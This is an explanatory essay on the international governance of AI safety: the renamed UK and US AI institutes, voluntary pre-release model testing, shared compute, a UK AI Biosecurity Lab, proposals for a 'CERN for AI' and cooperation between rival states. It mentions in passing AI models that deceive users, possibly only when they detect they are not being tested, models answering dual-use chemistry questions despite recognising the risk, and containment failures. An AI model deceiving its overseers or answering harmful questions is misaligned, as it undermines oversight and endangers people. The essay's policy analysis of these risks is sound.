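In 2025, the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 the US center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the network's new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

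The network's new name reflects a narrower role. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluations, whereas the network also promised solutions in its founding statement. Better measurement can reveal that a model deceives its users, but others have to find out how to prevent it. Individual members can still do that work, as the British institute does by funding alignment research.

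The US institute has continued to do useful work under its new name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the institute about chemistry knowledge that people could use for good or harm. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. It tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use.

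The American changes make it harder to judge what the institute and its partners have achieved. A related consortium grew from about 200 members to 280 before it, too, dropped "safety" from its name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the government has published no records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. In October 2026 the administration reportedly planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Researchers planning a five-year project with the institute can't be confident that its task or managers will be the same when they finish.

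Voluntary access is probably a bigger weakness. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US institute test their models before release, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). The White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, but this is voluntary too, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

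The British institute's experience shows that voluntary access can work well. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A few months later, Anthropic chose not to submit Mythos 5.1 before release, and the institute had no way to make it do so.

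Governments can also cut off access to models. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline to comply. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't think the security concern justified this. A similar order could stop a foreign institute's tests even if the company wanted them to continue.

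### Equipment that many groups share

A shared facility lets many research groups pursue their own questions with resources that a single group can't afford. Suppose 20 university groups each need a €20 million computer for two weeks a year. If each bought one, they would spend €400 million, and every machine would stand idle for 50 weeks. One shared machine would be busy for 40 weeks and cost each group €1 million. But a group with a promising result in March may have to wait until June for its next turn.

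This design saves money without reducing the number of independent attempts. Someone still has to decide who gets time on the machine, and a committee could favour fashionable projects. But the committee doesn't have to choose a single goal for everyone, as the manager of a directed grant programme does.

Europe already has public supercomputers, though they are small by the standards of AI companies. In 2024, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues counted about 32,000 specialised AI chips in the eight machines of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, in *CERN for AI*. Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year. The EU's newer AI Factories could each spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors at the time, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*. That is far too little to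 train a frontier model, but training probes on an open-weight model takes much less computing power.

The US National Deep Inference Fabric is closer to what interpretability researchers need. It hosts large open-weight models and lets researchers read and change the models' hidden states remotely, so a doctoral student with a laptop can run experiments that would otherwise require expensive hardware. It can't provide this access to models whose developers keep the weights private.

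### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which combines features of a shared facility and an institute. It will be an independent nonprofit with its own staff, but it will also support universities, companies and public health agencies. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* gives the main commitments:

| Contributor | Commitment |
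|---|---|
| British government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations; it "will look to" provide access to its models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its biology models and technical expertise |

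Up to two thirds of the £300 million is therefore the companies' own products and services. These may cost the companies less to provide than their stated value, as with Nvidia's pledge of computing power. They would also be hard to replace if a company withdrew, because credits for one company's model don't work on a rival's.

The lab will start by trying to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both efforts use AI to protect people and could succeed even without progress on deception or scalable oversight. The Hindustan Times describes a second objective, to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government's description mentions risks that AI makes worse but doesn't list tests of models or their safeguards among the lab's first tasks.

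The lab may still be a useful precedent, because OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, have both agreed to give the same public organisation access to their models. The announcement also included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*), which probably matters more for research on the models themselves.

### What people mean by a CERN for AI

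European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do physics on a scale that none of them could afford alone. It mainly builds and runs machines such as the Large Hadron Collider, which collides particles so that physicists can study what comes out. In 2021 about 2,500 staff operated facilities used by some 11,000 scientists, most of whom worked for universities and institutes elsewhere. Each member state has one vote on the council that governs CERN, as Chatham House explains.

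The real CERN is therefore closer to a large shared facility than to a single research team. People who call for a CERN for AI often want to centralise more than this, and they disagree about what the laboratory should do:

| Purpose | What the laboratory would do | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Study safety | Test and analyse models that others have built | Access to companies' models, training data and records |
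| Build trustworthy models | Train its own advanced models | Tens of billions of euros, and staff whom companies also want |
| Replace company projects | Carry out the most dangerous development in place of companies | Governments able to stop development elsewhere |

A safety laboratory could produce benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets that companies have little reason to pay for. Chatham House thinks it might also negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them. One team could then run the same test on every model, which could help with the rival test scores discussed earlier. But the laboratory would probably not control any of the most capable systems. Its researchers would also work further from the people who first notice a failure in training, so it could have the same access problems as today's institutes.

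A laboratory that trained its own models would have every checkpoint and reward, so if a model began to deceive its users, researchers could trace the behaviour back through training without asking a company's permission. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) summarises one such plan, by Yoshua Bengio and researchers at several institutions, in which states would pool computing, data and talent. The plan's stated reasons include sovereignty and economic competitiveness as well as security. These are reasons to build powerful models quickly, so the laboratory could become another competitor.

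Replacing company projects with a joint laboratory could end the race between them. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares an international laboratory with a national "Manhattan Project" for AGI. It uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent for the international laboratory's rules. A joint laboratory could stop at a dangerous point without losing to a rival, but only if governments had stopped all other developers. There would then be no second team to catch its mistakes or try a different approach.

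### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has one of the more detailed plans for a joint laboratory. The laboratory would start with EU and other European Economic Area countries and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. It would study interpretability and reliability, turn promising methods into advanced models, develop public applications and work on hardware.

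Programme directors would fund outside teams at universities and companies, following the model of DARPA, while permanent staff would work together in-house, where they could exchange ideas quickly and handle sensitive material. Juijn and colleagues, who work for the Centre, propose one site for the researchers and one to five separate computing sites.

The two tracks partly solve the problem of secrecy. A university team could publish its experiments on a small model, while in-house staff guarded the weights of a frontier model under stricter rules. Juijn and colleagues want research to be open where that is responsible and secure where necessary. Countries could also join at different levels, so that a new member wouldn't automatically get the most sensitive technology. Sharing results between levels would be difficult. If the in-house team found that a published safety method failed on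 the frontier model, the university team would need to know why, and the explanation might reveal how the model worked.

The member countries would keep ultimate control through a board. Two independent groups of experts would advise on the laboratory's mission and on scaling and deploying its models. For a legal basis, the Centre suggests a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU partnership that can include companies.

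The joint laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years, or about €10–12 billion a year. That is roughly ten times what Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, planned to give in 2026. However, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, and the estimate for the laboratory dates from 2024. A laboratory with this budget could do a great deal of safety research, but it is much less certain that it could also keep up with the strongest companies.

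The Centre wants the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from the first day, and eventually to be able to advance the most capable systems responsibly. These aims could conflict. If a model earned licence fees but failed a test for deception, the board would face much the same choice as a company's managers.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the idea of a CERN for AI lacks a detailed plan. The Centre's blueprint addresses some of this criticism by proposing a budget, a membership and a legal form, but it is a plan for Europe and its partners. A laboratory that included both the United States and China would raise harder questions, such as which country would hold the model weights and what would happen to them if the partners stopped cooperating.

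### A bottom-up alternative

Governments could copy how physicists organise experiments instead of starting with a large organisation. In "big science", groups at many universities agree on an experiment they all need, divide up the preparation and share the results. Over 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories contributed to the Large Hadron Collider.

AI safety researchers could do something similar with a training run. Suppose 30 groups want to know when deception first appears in a model and which rewards encourage it. Governments could pay to train a model for them to study, save hundreds of checkpoints and publish a full record of the training data and rewards. Interpretability researchers could look for changes in the hidden states, while another team tested behaviour and a third retrained early checkpoints with different rewards. Researchers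 could take part without changing employers, adopting the same methods or settling their disagreements.

This would give outsiders the evidence that companies are most reluctant to share, probably for far less than €30 billion. But the model might be too weak to show the failures of the strongest systems, and a strong one might be unsafe to publish. Thirty groups would also need someone to settle disagreements about the training run, since they couldn't easily repeat it.

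### How far the comparison with CERN holds

Physicists at CERN can share most of what they find because records of particle collisions are of little use to criminals, but a stolen frontier model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Giving outside researchers access can also threaten companies' security, since some tests may require a copy of the model. Chatham House suggests that security is less of a problem for mechanistic interpretability, which may not need the latest models. A joint laboratory could therefore be fairly open about much of its basic research, but it could share less as its work came closer to the frontier.

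The commercial difference may be just as important. The Higgs boson can't be sold as a product, so CERN's member states lose little by sharing its discovery. They would have much more reason to argue over who could profit from a powerful AI model. A public AI laboratory could also lose researchers to companies with more computing power and much higher pay, whereas no company has a larger collider than CERN's.

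CERN's physicists also had a clearer question, whether the Higgs boson existed, and a theory of how a collider might find it. AI safety researchers disagree about which problems matter and what would count as a solution. A public laboratory could therefore spend years on a disappointing method, as it might have done with sparse autoencoders in 2023. The Centre for Future Generations tries to avoid this by asking for several ambitious lines of research at once. That seems sensible, but it weakens the case for one laboratory, because researchers pursuing different approaches have less need to share a building or a director.

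AI research facilities can be ready sooner than a particle collider. The Large Hadron Collider took about a decade to design and build, while a data centre can open with some of its chips and add more later. A new institution would still have to agree on its members, hire staff and wait for equipment. If that took two years, and a safety problem then needed four research steps of six months each, the first complete solution would arrive after four years, whereas existing groups could have started work immediately. A new laboratory is therefore a poor way to address failures that companies expect in their next few models, but a better way to study basic questions that might remain open for a decade.

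### Whether inspection matters more

A common objection is that governments need inspectors and enforcement more than another laboratory. Companies already leave out known safeguards, and a new laboratory couldn't make them use its discoveries or hand over their models. Chatham House notes that aerospace companies have a legal duty to share safety information, while AI companies mostly choose what to disclose. It suggests that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, may be a better model in some respects.

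A legal right to inspect would make each public design more useful. With it, the British institute could have tested Mythos 5.1 before release whether or not Anthropic agreed, and a safety laboratory could study a failure as it happened. Granting that right might cost a government far less than training a frontier model. For failures that companies already know how to prevent, such as running agents with too little monitoring, enforcement would probably do more good than further research.

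Inspectors need reliable methods, however. An IAEA inspector can measure uranium, but nobody has an equally good way to tell whether a model would deceive its users if it detected that it wasn't being tested. If the law required a model to pass a poor test, companies could comply without making the model much safer. Some research therefore has to come before strict rules, but the law could require companies to report containment failures before that research is done.

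Existing institutes and universities could do much of that research if they had better access. The objection is strongest against a laboratory meant to replace company projects, because governments would have to ban those projects and carry out inspections to make sure nobody was continuing them in secret. If they could already enforce such a ban, they would have solved much of the problem of racing before the laboratory opened.

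### Cooperation between rival states

The institute network leaves out China, and the European plan for a joint laboratory begins with friendly countries. Rival governments may share an interest in preventing an accident, but they also worry that joint research will help the other side. At the G7 summit in June 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron called for democracies to cooperate and said they ultimately want to keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments. An open international laboratory would work against that aim.

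Bucknall and colleagues (2025) studied which areas of technical AI safety geopolitical rivals could work on together. They considered whether a project might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to cause harm. They concluded that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. Verification means checking whether a claim about an AI system is true, or whether a country is keeping an agreement.

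The distinction is useful because "AI safety" covers very different kinds of work. Two governments could develop a way to confirm how a data centre is using its chips without revealing the model on them, and each would benefit if the other could trust the result. By contrast, a joint test of whether models can help design a pathogen might require experts to exchange dangerous questions and answers. Google's double-blind trial suggests a possible compromise, because encryption can let an outsider test a model without showing the developer the questions. However, rival governments would need much more confidence in the equipment than two cooperating organisations do.

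The Paris call for AI safety and security is a broader attempt at cooperation. On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 participants, including national leaders, company executives and researchers, some by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the institute network. The tests would focus particularly on hacking, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control.

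The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. This could reduce fragmentation more than the document's general promises. If the repository included test settings, scoring rules and individual answers, researchers could reanalyse each other's results and find out why two tests gave different results. With only headline scores, it would mostly collect conflicting results without explaining them.

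The six signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, BetaKit reports. Britain, Japan, the US and China didn't sign, though the British and Japanese leaders and the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) says the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister supported more technical exchange but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

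The call remains open to new signatories. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI a priority when his country leads the G20 in 2027. This would bring the discussion to the governments of the United States and China, both G20 members, whose companies build most of the world's leading models. A shared system for reporting failures might be a more realistic first goal for them than a joint laboratory, since neither would have to hand over its models.
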